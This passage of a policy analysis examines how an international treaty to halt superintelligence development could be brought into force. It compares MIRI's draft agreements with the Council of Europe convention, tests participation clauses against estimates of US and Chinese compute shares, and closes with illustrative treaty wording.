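Eleven states outside the Council of Europe, including the United States, Canada and Japan, helped to draft the convention and can sign it. China did not take part, so it could join only after the convention enters into force, and only by invitation with the agreement of every party. A Chinese ratification therefore can't count towards the five needed for entry into force. This matters little for a human rights convention but would be a serious defect in a treaty meant to restrain the leading AI developers.

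The convention needs only five ratifications, but it gained just one in about the time the High Seas Treaty took to gain sixty. The clause is unlikely to be the obstacle. More likely, governments see no urgency and have domestic work to do first. Switzerland signed in March 2025 and was still discussing how to implement and ratify the convention in September 2026. Ratifying was comparatively easy for the EU because it will apply the convention entirely through existing laws.

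### Two drafts with no entry-into-force clause

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, believes that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft of an agreement, led by the United States and China, to stop anyone from building it.

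The draft bans training that uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴. It also restricts research that would make AI more capable or the agreement harder to verify. Owners would have to keep any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) in a monitored facility. Running at 40% of full speed, the largest cluster allowed outside such a facility would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP by itself.

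A related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The draft has the same training limits but gives many more states a share in running the treaty.

Neither text has an article on entry into force. MIRI's *Summary* describes all fifteen articles of the November 2025 draft, and none deals with it. The book's treaty also has fifteen articles, and none explains how states would ratify or who would act as depositary. Both texts still use the date of entry into force in other provisions.

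The drafters may have thought the question important despite this gap. They offer both texts as examples for governments to negotiate over, and those who drafted the book's treaty acknowledge in its annotations that they are not well versed in international law. Governments also tend to leave such clauses until late in a negotiation, as they did with the CTBT.

If states adopted either text unchanged and agreed on nothing else, the default rule in the Vienna Convention would apply, and every negotiating state would have to consent before the treaty entered into force. For an agreement negotiated only by the United States and China, this would work like a clause naming those two states, which is close to what MIRI wants. The book's treaty has a council of fifteen states, so dozens of governments might negotiate it. Any one of them could then block its entry into force, however little AI it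 developed.

| | Council of Europe convention | Draft by Scher and colleagues | Treaty from If Anyone Builds It |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Condition for entry into force** | Five signatories, including three member states | None | None |
| **Governing body** | Conference of all parties | Executive council, at first the US and China, deciding by consensus | Conference of all parties, and an executive council of 15 that decides mostly by majority |
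| **Funding** | Non-member parties contribute to the conference's costs | Members of the executive council | All parties, on a scale based on the UN's |
| **Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP** | No rule | US and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing | An international agency reviews it; no reply within 30 days counts as approval |
| **Amendments** | Every party must accept | Consensus of the executive council | Any party can block |
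| **Notice for leaving** | Three months, to the start of the next month | 12 months | 12 months |

### A requirement hidden in the operating rules

The November draft has no participation threshold, but it could hardly operate without both the United States and China. They are the only founding members of the executive council, which sets policy, adopts the budget and approves short-notice inspections. They also fund the technical body that does the daily work. If China never joined, no member state could get approval for training above 10²² FLOP, because a Chinese inspector must be physically present and agree to the training. Scher and colleagues state in their commentary that no agreement would be viable without both countries.

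This is a poor substitute for a named-state clause, because operating rules don't release members from their obligations. If the agreement started without China, its members would still have to obey the ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP and would also lose the right to do smaller training runs. The same would happen if China joined and later left, unless the remaining members could change the rule.

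The book's treaty has the opposite weakness, because it could operate without either country. Its executive council has five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten for elected members. A quorum is two thirds of the council, or ten members, so the ten elected members could meet without any of the permanent five. Eight votes would be enough to approve an inspection. If such a treaty needed only a small number of ratifications, it could enter into force among states that have no advanced AI developers. Britain's ambassador made the same complaint about a simple count of ratifications during the test ban talks.

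### Whether other states would follow

An agreement between only two countries would not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they think the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. These estimates cover only the time needed to reach the American or Chinese frontier of 2025, and nobody knows how much longer it would take to get from there to superintelligence. But they suggest that the agreement resembles the earlier example in which three states must all show restraint, and that more states would become indispensable as they catch up.

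MIRI expects nearly all other states to join once the two leading powers have done so. The benefits of joining would include security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and states that still refused would face economic sanctions. This seems plausible for states that depend heavily on American or Chinese trade and have no advanced AI industry of their own. For other states, membership under the November draft is rather unattractive. They would have no vote on the executive council unless its members agreed to admit them, and they would have to submit their larger training runs to American and Chinese inspectors. In the laboratory experiment by Dannenberg and colleagues, membership rose when players had a say in their obligations, but ordinary members of this agreement would have little say in theirs.

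A member outside the executive council would have some influence. Each member would send a representative to the division that decides which research to restrict, and the council could invite other members to its discussions. Joining would also cost little, because the council's members pay the regular budget. MIRI would keep the council small because the rules may have to change quickly as AI develops, and two governments can agree faster than a hundred. However, either government can veto any change, so the council could deadlock.

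The book's treaty gives every party a vote in an annual conference and a chance of election to the council, which probably makes it more appealing to middle-sized states. But the governments with the most advanced AI would have to accept that a majority of the council could approve an inspection on their territory over their objections. Scher and colleagues think that militarily and economically powerful states will join only if doing so serves their interests.

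### What depends on the date

Under both texts, a model that exists at entry into force remains lawful however much computing went into it, but any further training counts as "post-training" and may use no more than 10²³ FLOP. A developer would therefore have a strong reason to finish its largest model before the treaty takes effect. In the earlier example, 10,000 chips performed 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, 35 times the treaty's limit for training a new model. A 180-day waiting period after the last required ratification, like the CTBT's, would leave ample time for such a run.

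Before the treaty takes effect, signatories would have a duty under the Vienna Convention not to defeat its purpose. A last-minute training run might or might not breach that duty, because the treaty's purpose is to stop progress towards superintelligence, but its text accepts every model that exists when it takes effect.

The date of entry into force also determines which countries keep an advantage. According to MIRI, about 30 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. Their owners could go on using them, while a state without such a model could no longer train one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly divides states that already had nuclear weapons from those that did not. A country that is still catching up may want to delay entry into force until it has a large model of its own.

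A long delay before entry into force would make the training limit less effective. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that better algorithms have cut the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability by two-thirds each year. If that continued, 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve after two years what 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have achieved at the start. The larger figure exceeds the estimated training compute of DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B, two models from 2025. After a delay as long as the Kyoto Protocol's, almost seven years, the factor would be about 2,000 instead of nine. The trend is an average that may not hold, and a single discovery can bring faster progress. According to the same research, the transformer design behind modern language models brought roughly two years' worth of progress.

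The drafters expected this problem and let the agreement's technical body propose lowering the limits. In an emergency, its director-general could lower them at once for thirty days, but keeping them lower after that would require the executive council's agreement. None of these bodies would exist before the agreement entered into force, so until then only the negotiating states could lower the limits, by agreeing on a new text.

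A smaller gap affects states that join late. The book's treaty gives each party 120 days from entry into force to gather its large chip clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of them. Read literally, the article means that a state joining a year later would already have missed the deadline. A separate rule for latecomers, which most treaties have, would avoid this.

### Chips for members only

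Both drafts make access to AI chips a privilege of membership. Under Article I, only parties may own or operate chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. The book's treaty sets out the trade rules:

- Sales of AI chips between parties normally go ahead, but the international agency tracks them.
- Sales of chip-making equipment between parties need a decision each time, based on the risk that the buyer will divert the equipment or leave the treaty.
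- The agency normally refuses sales of either to non-parties.
- Other advanced chips, made at 28 nanometres or finer, can go to non-parties only with the agency's permission. This covers many ordinary processors.

The Montreal Protocol's restrictions threatened outsiders with the loss of export markets as well as supplies. The AI restrictions would work almost entirely by denying supplies, and they could be powerful because there are few other suppliers. MIRI notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips, that TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan and that ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines TSMC uses. The restrictions would therefore depend on cooperation from Taiwan and the Netherlands, neither of which would be a founding member of the coalition. The United States has considerable influence over both, which is a reason to expect their cooperation but does not guarantee it.

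Taiwan would probably be unable to ratify, because China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement for AI similar to Taiwan's position under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty, but it declares itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts inspections under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. The Montreal Protocol also let members exempt a non-party that followed its rules. Article I as drafted has no such exemption, so it would deny chip-making capabilities to the territory that produces most of the world's AI chips.

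Denying new supplies would also leave non-parties with whatever chips they already had. The drafts rely first on diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans to deal with those chips. As a last resort, members could sabotage or attack facilities where they had credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. Parties to the book's treaty agree in advance not to regard such an attack as aggression, but a non-party has not agreed to this and is still protected by the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. The text argues that self-defence may justify striking first, but that reading of the Charter is contested even for ordinary military threats.

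The threat might push a small state to join. It would be much less credible against a nuclear-armed state, and carrying it out could start the kind of war the agreement is partly meant to avoid. MIRI argues that states alarmed enough about superintelligence might attack anyway, and that the agreement makes this less likely by giving them inspections and a way to settle disputes first.

### Giving up chips on the way out

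Under either text, a state must give twelve months' notice before leaving. In the book's treaty, it must also decide that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. This wording is borrowed from arms control treaties and leaves the judgement to the state. During the notice period, the state must hand its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment over to international control or make them permanently inoperable. After leaving, it still faces the risk of sanctions and attack if it tries to build superintelligence.

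These terms are far stricter than those under which Canada left the Kyoto Protocol. They remove most of the advantage a country could gain by joining, learning what its rivals are doing, and then leaving to race ahead of them. But they also make joining riskier. A government that doubts the agreement will last may not want to join if leaving would mean losing its whole AI industry.

A state that withdraws to build superintelligence is the least likely to surrender its chips voluntarily. The November draft allows the executive council and the technical body to take steps to remove a withdrawing state's capacity during the twelve-month notice period. But the council acts by consensus, and each of its members can veto the technical body's decisions. If the United States or China gave notice, it would apparently keep its veto throughout that period and could block steps against itself. The same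 voting rule would make it hard to find either country in breach. The book's treaty would let a majority decide, but the other members would still have to enforce the decision against one of the world's two most powerful states.

Neither text ends the agreement if one leading member leaves. The other leading member would have to give its own notice of withdrawal, and if it waited two months to do so, it would be bound two months longer than its rival.

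### Building up to the agreement in stages

MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the November draft in one step. Its summary describes how the United States and China might work towards it:

1. They jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Each starts tracking chips and research at home, and they share limited information.
2. They set up secure lines between senior officials, exchange information about their most capable systems and notify each other before major training runs.
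3. They negotiate limits that each can verify and test the verification methods together.
4. They turn these commitments into the full agreement. Other countries join, and members try to persuade those that stay out.

No stage has a participation condition, and the two governments must agree each time before moving to the next. That suits the first two stages, in which neither government gives up much and no third country can block progress. It would also let them develop verification before they rely on it, as the CTBT's signatories did with their monitoring network. At the fourth stage, however, a government that halted its own training first could fall behind if the other delayed ratification.

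The two texts also differ on whether there is time for stages. Scher and colleagues argue that arms control has usually developed in stages, and that smaller steps allow governments to act before they are willing to accept a halt. The annotations to the book's treaty advise against taking smaller steps first, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late. Scher and colleagues accept part of that argument, warning that each year of delay spreads chips to more places, makes secret state facilities more likely, and makes an agreement harder to verify.

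## Drafting the clause for an AI restriction treaty

A drafter adding an entry-into-force clause to either of MIRI's texts might start with the Paris Agreement's threshold of 55% of global emissions and apply the same percentage to computing capacity. The effect would be very different, because a few countries hold most of the world's AI chips.

### Who could block a share of computing

The newest estimate of AI computing capacity by country, dated 27 October 2026, is in *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research institute that worked from customs records. By this estimate, 72% of the capacity added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18%.

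Under the blocking rule for share clauses, the United States could block any threshold above 28%, and China only one above 90%. The United States alone would satisfy a 55% clause. Adding a second condition of 55 parties, as in the Paris Agreement, would require 54 more states, but China would not have to be one of them.

Raising the threshold to 91% so that it requires China would also require states with half of the remaining capacity. The United States and China together supply 82 points, so the other nine must come from the 18 that everyone else holds. Any group of states with more than nine points could then block the treaty. A separate threshold for capacity outside the United States has much the same problem. China could block the treaty if that threshold were above about 64%, but even a 65% threshold would also require states with nearly half of the remaining capacity. A drafter who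 wants to require China's participation should instead name China in the clause.

Other estimates give somewhat different figures, partly because they measure different things.

| Covered quantity | US share | China's share | US can block above | China can block above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity located in the country, added since 2022 | 72% | 10% | 28% | 90% |
| Performance of large chip clusters, May 2025 | 75% | 15% | 25% | 85% |
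| Capacity owned by the country's companies, end of 2025 | At least 71% | 5% | 29% or less | 95% |
| Number of AI chips | Not given | 18% | Not given | 82% |

MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank presentation, still gives the two 2025 cluster shares from an earlier Epoch AI survey. The estimate of Chinese ownership comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, and the American figure is Epoch AI's combined share for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The chip count comes from a Taiwanese news report, 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China's share is larger by that count because many of its chips are less powerful.

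China could not block a 55% clause on any of these measures.

### Which chips to credit to which state

A chip in Malaysia that belongs to an American company could count for either country. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, found that this choice can matter greatly. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland occupy nine positions in the AI supply chain, but activity on Swiss territory accounts for only one. Vietnam has the reverse pattern, with one position through its companies and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov warn that neither a company's headquarters nor the location of an activity proves that a government controls it.

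For a training limit, location is probably the better basis, because the host state can send police and inspectors into the building. But developers can rent chips in another country, so the treaty has to make both the host state and the developer's home state responsible for enforcing the limit. The clause should still credit each chip only once.

Some chips are hidden. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, where one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total.

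These figures give a rough idea of how much secrecy could distort a share clause. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If only the smuggling estimate is uncertain, China's share is between about 9% and 17%, so the threshold above which it could block entry into force is between 83% and 91%. That uncertainty would make a 90% clause hard to apply but wouldn't affect a 55% clause.

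Looking for large buildings would not settle the matter. According to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), the sixty or so largest AI data centres known in July 2026, including some under construction, had capacity equal to only about 27% of what was deployed worldwide. Official figures are also incomplete. For example, the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound.

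Shares can also change quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the capacity sold each quarter is doubling every nine months. If that continues, chips installed today will make up about 40% of the world's capacity in a year. If China received 20% of the new capacity, its share would rise from 10% to about 16%, and China could block any threshold above 84%. A body that the states had agreed on before the treaty starts would therefore need to measure the shares perhaps twice a year.

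### Counting chip production or developers instead

A clause based on chip production would depend on Taiwan, where TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025), one of the MIRI draft's main contributors, suggests that about three factories make all the main processor parts.

Suppose Taiwan makes 90% of AI chips. If the total includes its output but Taiwan can't ratify, all other states together would hold only 10%, so a 55% clause could never be met. Crediting chips to the country where their designer is based would instead give the United States an overwhelming share. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026.

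Ordinary trade statistics would give a different result again. According to the World Trade Atlas (2026), no single country or group accounted for a quarter or more of the trade in integrated circuits in 2024. A drafter can't use such figures to set a threshold for AI chips, because the category covers all kinds of chips and the dataset includes Taiwan in a group called "Other Asia".

Counting developers would come closer to what the treaty restricts. Epoch AI points out that much of the world's AI capacity is not used by the companies that build the most advanced models. Total capacity is therefore only a loose guide to who could build the next one. In a chart by Poleg, with data to August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing used to train frontier models. The chart includes only models with a published estimate, so a secret project would not appear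 in it.

If an annex listed ten leading developers, six of them American, three Chinese and one French, the United States could block any threshold above 40% and China any above 70%. A threshold of 75% would require both countries but not France. This is the only measure considered here that requires the two main rivals without also giving smaller holders a veto. However, it is easy to manipulate, because a company can split in two or move its headquarters. Fixing the list at adoption to prevent this would amount to naming the United States and China indirectly.

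### Four clauses and four ways to fail

The table tests four possible clauses. The third requires the United States, China, 90% of computing capacity, and three suppliers to the chip industry: the Netherlands for chip-making machines, South Korea for memory, and Japan for materials and equipment. The fourth begins with the United States and China and adds obligations as others join.

| Clause | China refuses | US Senate does not act | A third state with a capable developer refuses | A non-party publishes a powerful open-weight model |
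|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any fifty states | In force without China | In force without the US | In force without that state | Not prevented |
| The US and China | Not in force | Not in force, unless the president can use an executive agreement | In force without that state | Not prevented |
| Those two, 90% of computing and three chip suppliers | Not in force | Same as above | Not in force if it is a named supplier or holds enough computing; otherwise in force without it | Fewer possible publishers, but not prevented |
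| The US and China, widening in stages | Not in force | Same as above | First stage in force; later stages may stall | Not prevented |

The fifty-state clause is the easiest to meet and the least useful. If the treaty took effect without the United States and China, its members would hold at most 18% of computing capacity. They would probably include few of the states racing to build advanced AI, and any member with a capable developer would give up its own progress while the leaders continued. The treaty could still set up an inspectorate for the two leaders to join later. Its entry into force would also give the US Senate a deadline, as the Chemical Weapons Convention's did.

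Naming the United States and China in the clause ensures that neither is bound while the other is free, the outcome each most wants to avoid. If the United States ratifies and China refuses, the treaty doesn't take effect and the United States loses nothing. But the clause can't make China agree, and it lets either government demand concessions in exchange for ratifying. As in the earlier three-state example, a looser clause wouldn't remove that power.

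Senate inaction would block three of the four clauses. The clause should not specify how a state approves the treaty, so that the president could use an executive agreement. But closing down large training runs and admitting Chinese inspectors would probably require new laws and money, so a president who avoided the two-thirds Senate vote might still need majorities in both houses.

The third clause may give little extra assurance, although it looks the most protective. If each of the five named states were 90% likely to ratify, independently of the others, the chance that all five would ratify would be only 59%. The ratifying states would also need to hold 90% of the world's computing capacity. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so the remaining 10% could still be dangerous. One per cent of the world's capacity is about 171,000 H100-equivalents.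 Running at 40% of full speed for 100 days, those chips could perform nearly 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost 600 times MIRI's training limit.

A state with a capable developer may therefore hold too little computing for a share clause to require its participation. Naming every such state in the clause would solve that problem but let each of them block the treaty. Not naming them seems better if the members can stop them in other ways, such as cutting off their supply of chips.

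Starting with two states fits this reasoning, but by Scher and colleagues' estimate the treaty would have only a couple of years to add members before the next developer caught up. Only three of the twelve treaties compared earlier entered into force within two years of opening for signature. Before the halt begins, the founding states should therefore agree on which states must join next and what happens if they don't.

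### Open-weight models from outside

No participation clause can stop a non-party from publishing a model, and members can't undo the release by suspending the treaty. The training article in the MIRI draft would also do little about copies inside member states, because it bans large training runs but not the use of models that others have trained. Scher and colleagues think nobody can prevent the use of models published before the treaty, so they aim instead to stop large modifications to them.

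Smaller modifications would still be possible. The draft permits up to 10²² FLOP of training without approval, and the largest cluster it allows outside monitored facilities could perform that much in about 18 days at 40% of full speed. A drafter could add a ban on running any new model trained above the limit. Inspectors could enforce the ban in large data centres, but they would be unlikely to find every small group of chips.

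An escalator clause, which lets members exceed their limits when an outsider does, might make matters worse in an AI treaty. Matching a rival's cruisers can restore a military balance, but if advanced AI is dangerous to everyone, including the state that builds it, training a second dangerous model only adds to the risk. The clause makes more sense if governments mainly fear falling behind a rival. They will probably fear both AI itself and falling behind, so a narrower exemption might let members build defences against the published model while keeping the ban on larger training runs.

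Members can do more before a release than after it, by restricting chip sales to non-parties and giving them reasons to join. These measures belong elsewhere in the treaty, but the participation threshold should include the states needed to carry them out.

### Making room for Taiwan

Fisheries agreements can include Taiwan even though it can't ratify them as a state. Taiwan has a large fishing fleet, so rules for high-seas fishing would work badly without it. The 2000 convention on tuna and other highly migratory fish in the western and central Pacific therefore has an annex for "fishing entities". Taiwan delivered a written instrument accepting the convention's rules and takes part in its commission as "Chinese Taipei", alongside China.

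The same convention shows how a treaty can include Taiwan without counting it towards entry into force. Only ratifications by states counted. At first, the convention required ratification by three states north of latitude 20° north and seven south of it. After three years, ratification by any thirteen states was enough, and the convention entered into force that way in June 2004. Taiwan joined afterwards.

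Another model is the World Trade Organization, which Taiwan joined in January 2002 as a "separate customs territory", a category based on control over trade policy instead of statehood. An AI treaty could similarly define a "chip-producing entity" as a territory that controls its own chip exports. This would go further than the nuclear inspection arrangement Scher and colleagues suggest as a model, because Taiwan would have obligations, and perhaps a vote, under the treaty itself.

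China accepted both precedents, but it might not accept a similar arrangement for AI. Fish and tariffs are less sensitive than a technology with military uses, and inspections in Taiwan could raise the question of whose permission inspectors need. Making Taiwan's acceptance a condition for entry into force would let Taipei block the treaty, and would let Beijing block it indirectly by objecting to the wording. The treaty would be more robust if it could enter into force without Taiwan, provided the founders had already agreed separately on how to track TSMC's chips.

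Taiwan can also act through its own laws. In June 2026 it was considering curbs on AI chip sales to China, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026). Unauthorised exports of these chips to China were not then a crime in Taiwan, and its leaders were uneasy about restricting an industry that had made its stock market the world's fifth largest. A US–China treaty would partly reverse the purpose of such controls, since China would become a permitted customer and states outside the treaty would face the restrictions.

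### The rush before the start

Shortening the waiting period from 180 days to 30 would not stop developers from rushing to train models that the treaty would later forbid. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents running at 40% of full speed would reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours.

Such a rush would probably favour the United States. Epoch AI reports that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the estimated capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China would therefore have good reason to demand a standstill (a halt to large training runs from the date of signature). The United States might accept one because it would keep its existing lead.

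The standstill should begin when both countries have signed, so that neither stops alone. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention is too vague to serve as a standstill, so provisionally applying the training limit would be clearer. The treaty should also cover training runs already in progress. It could require developers to stop them and store the unfinished models under seal, because exempting them would encourage companies to start as many as possible just before signature.

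The treaty could also remove much of the reward for rushing by accepting only models finished by a set date before entry into force, such as the day negotiations opened or the day the text was adopted. The MIRI draft, by contrast, accepts every model that exists at entry into force. Developers could record a digital fingerprint of each model's weights, a short code calculated from the file, so that inspectors could later tell whether a model was on the original list without seeing the weights. A fingerprint can't show how a model was trained, so inspectors would still need the developer's records.

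Checking the standstill would be easier at large sites. Scher and colleagues recommend that governments start tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the treaty enters into force and prioritize those above 10,000. Under their plan, monitoring of the largest clusters would begin on the first day, while finding the smallest covered ones would take about two years. Checks on a standstill could follow the same order.

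A time limit on the standstill would give the Senate a deadline, which a clause naming the United States does not provide by itself. If the standstill expired eighteen months after signature, senators would know that Chinese developers could resume large training runs on that date. The time limit could also help senators who opposed the treaty, because they would only have to wait for the standstill to expire.

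### A limit that gets weaker while states ratify

There is no settled compute limit to put in the treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals that would start regulating AI development at limits from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year, as MIRI's draft assumes, that ten-thousandfold range represents more than eight years of progress. Some of the proposals would revise the limit at least once a year, and others as often as every couple of months.

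A formula could keep the limit current before entry into force by dividing it by three for each year after adoption. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two. After a little over four years it would reach 10²², the level at which MIRI's draft starts to require approval, so the approval threshold would have to fall as well.

A formula lets parliaments know what they are approving, but a single discovery could outpace it. The treaty could let a preparatory commission lower the limit further, within a stated range. The limit should stop falling at entry into force, when the treaty's research restrictions begin and its permanent body takes over.

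Other technical numbers need similar flexibility. In August 2025, Scher described a draft that set the threshold for monitoring clusters at about eight H100-equivalents. The version published in November raised it to sixteen.

### Requiring everyone, starting small, or not waiting

The argument for requiring every capable state to join before the treaty takes effect is that, if superintelligence threatens people everywhere, one state that builds it defeats the treaty for all. A partial treaty might even help a state that stayed out, since its competitors would have stopped. Scher and colleagues write that an effective halt must extend to all countries.

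An entry-into-force clause is a poor way to achieve universal membership, because the set of capable states keeps changing. If an annex lists them at adoption, it will leave out those that catch up later. If the treaty instead requires ratification by every state that has trained a model above some size, a government could gain a veto by training one, and other states might then offer it concessions to ratify. Universal membership is a reasonable goal, but making it a condition for entry into force would leave every state unbound while the last one decided whether to join.

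Those who would start with only a few members expect the founders' power to draw in other states. The Montreal Protocol and the Non-Proliferation Treaty both began with partial membership and became nearly universal. But as Scher and colleagues point out, four states obtained nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty or after leaving it. A nuclear treaty can survive such failures and still do much good, but by their account an AI treaty might not survive one.

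Countries outside the treaty may also be harder to pressure than they were over ozone. Governments clearly expect to gain far more from AI than they did from CFCs. Scher contrasts the CFC market, about $10 billion, with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion, though this exaggerates the difference because it compares the size of a market with the value of a company. A country outside the treaty that had its own chips and developers could decide that sanctions were worth enduring.

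A less demanding treaty might attract more members, including governments that reject a ban. Scholefield and colleagues propose one that would allow large training runs under strict oversight and let a network of national AI safety institutes pause them if the risks became unacceptable. But their proposal relies on tests of dangerous abilities, which the same review describes as an immature science. And in the laboratory experiment by Dannenberg and colleagues, halving members' obligations did not raise membership.

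Governments can track chips, protect whistleblowers and set up direct lines between officials without waiting for a treaty, and Scher and colleagues recommend all three. These steps don't need a participation threshold because each is useful to a state that takes it alone.

A pause by the United States alone might provide six months or so, which could be worthwhile if other governments used the time to agree on a halt, but it could also reduce China's reason to negotiate. Parallel national laws might avoid this problem. Congress could pass a law that stopped large training runs once the president certified that an equivalent Chinese law was in force, and China could pass a matching law. Together the laws would work like an entry-into-force clause naming both states, and the American one would need only ordinary majorities in Congress. But either country could repeal its law, and neither law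 would give inspectors access to the other country.

An even simpler argument for acting alone is that superintelligence, as Scher notes, may destroy the state that builds it, whereas a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage. A government certain of this would stop development whatever its rivals did, so it would not need a participation threshold. But governments are not certain, and models well short of superintelligence bring economic and military benefits. A threshold therefore matters more when governments disagree about the danger.

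### Illustrative wording

The following text is an illustration, not an extract from any existing draft. Numbers in square brackets would be open to negotiation.

> **Entry into force (illustrative)**
>
> 1. This Treaty enters into force 30 days after both the United States of America and the People's Republic of China have deposited instruments of ratification, acceptance or approval.
>
> 2. From the day on which both of those States have signed, every signatory shall provisionally apply the training limit in Article 4. This obligation ends if the Treaty is not in force [18] months after that day. If either of those States gives notice that it will stop applying the limit, the obligation ends for all signatories [60] days after the notice.
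>
> 3. An AI model counts as existing before this Treaty only if its training ended before [the date of adoption] and its developer registered it within [30] days of the home State's signature.
>
> 4. On entry into force, the training limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, divided by three for each full year since adoption. The Preparatory Commission may set a lower limit, but not below [10²²] FLOP.
>
> 5. A chip-producing entity that cannot ratify this Treaty may accept its obligations in writing. This acceptance does not count towards paragraph 1 and does not affect any Party's position on the entity's legal status.
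>
> 6. The Technical Body shall measure AI computing capacity by location every 1 January and 1 July. If Parties hold less than [95]% of the world total [18] months after entry into force, either State named in paragraph 1 may suspend Article 4 for itself on [90] days' notice. The other may then suspend it from the same date.
>
> 7. For a State that ratifies later, this Treaty enters into force 30 days after it deposits its instrument. Deadlines for declaring chips run from that date.

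Paragraph 1 gives a veto to only two states, because the treaty would achieve little without them. The thirty-day wait is short because the standstill in paragraph 2 begins much earlier, and the preparatory commission could use the time in between to hire inspectors and find the largest clusters.

The 95% threshold in paragraph 6 is a test for continuing the treaty after it has entered into force. By Epoch's current estimate, the United States and China hold 82% of capacity, so states with another 13% would need to join them to meet it. The measuring body would have to count a territory's capacity as belonging to a party if the territory had accepted the rules under paragraph 5. Missing the target would not end the treaty automatically, so a small state couldn't end it by staying out.

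Paragraph 6 is also the riskiest part of the text. A founder that regretted the treaty could use a shortfall as an excuse to resume training, and could even cause one by discouraging other states from joining. Removing the paragraph would make the treaty more durable, but neither founder could then respond to a capable state outside the treaty without withdrawing completely. A drafter might reasonably remove it if the founders were confident they could deny chips to any state that stayed out.
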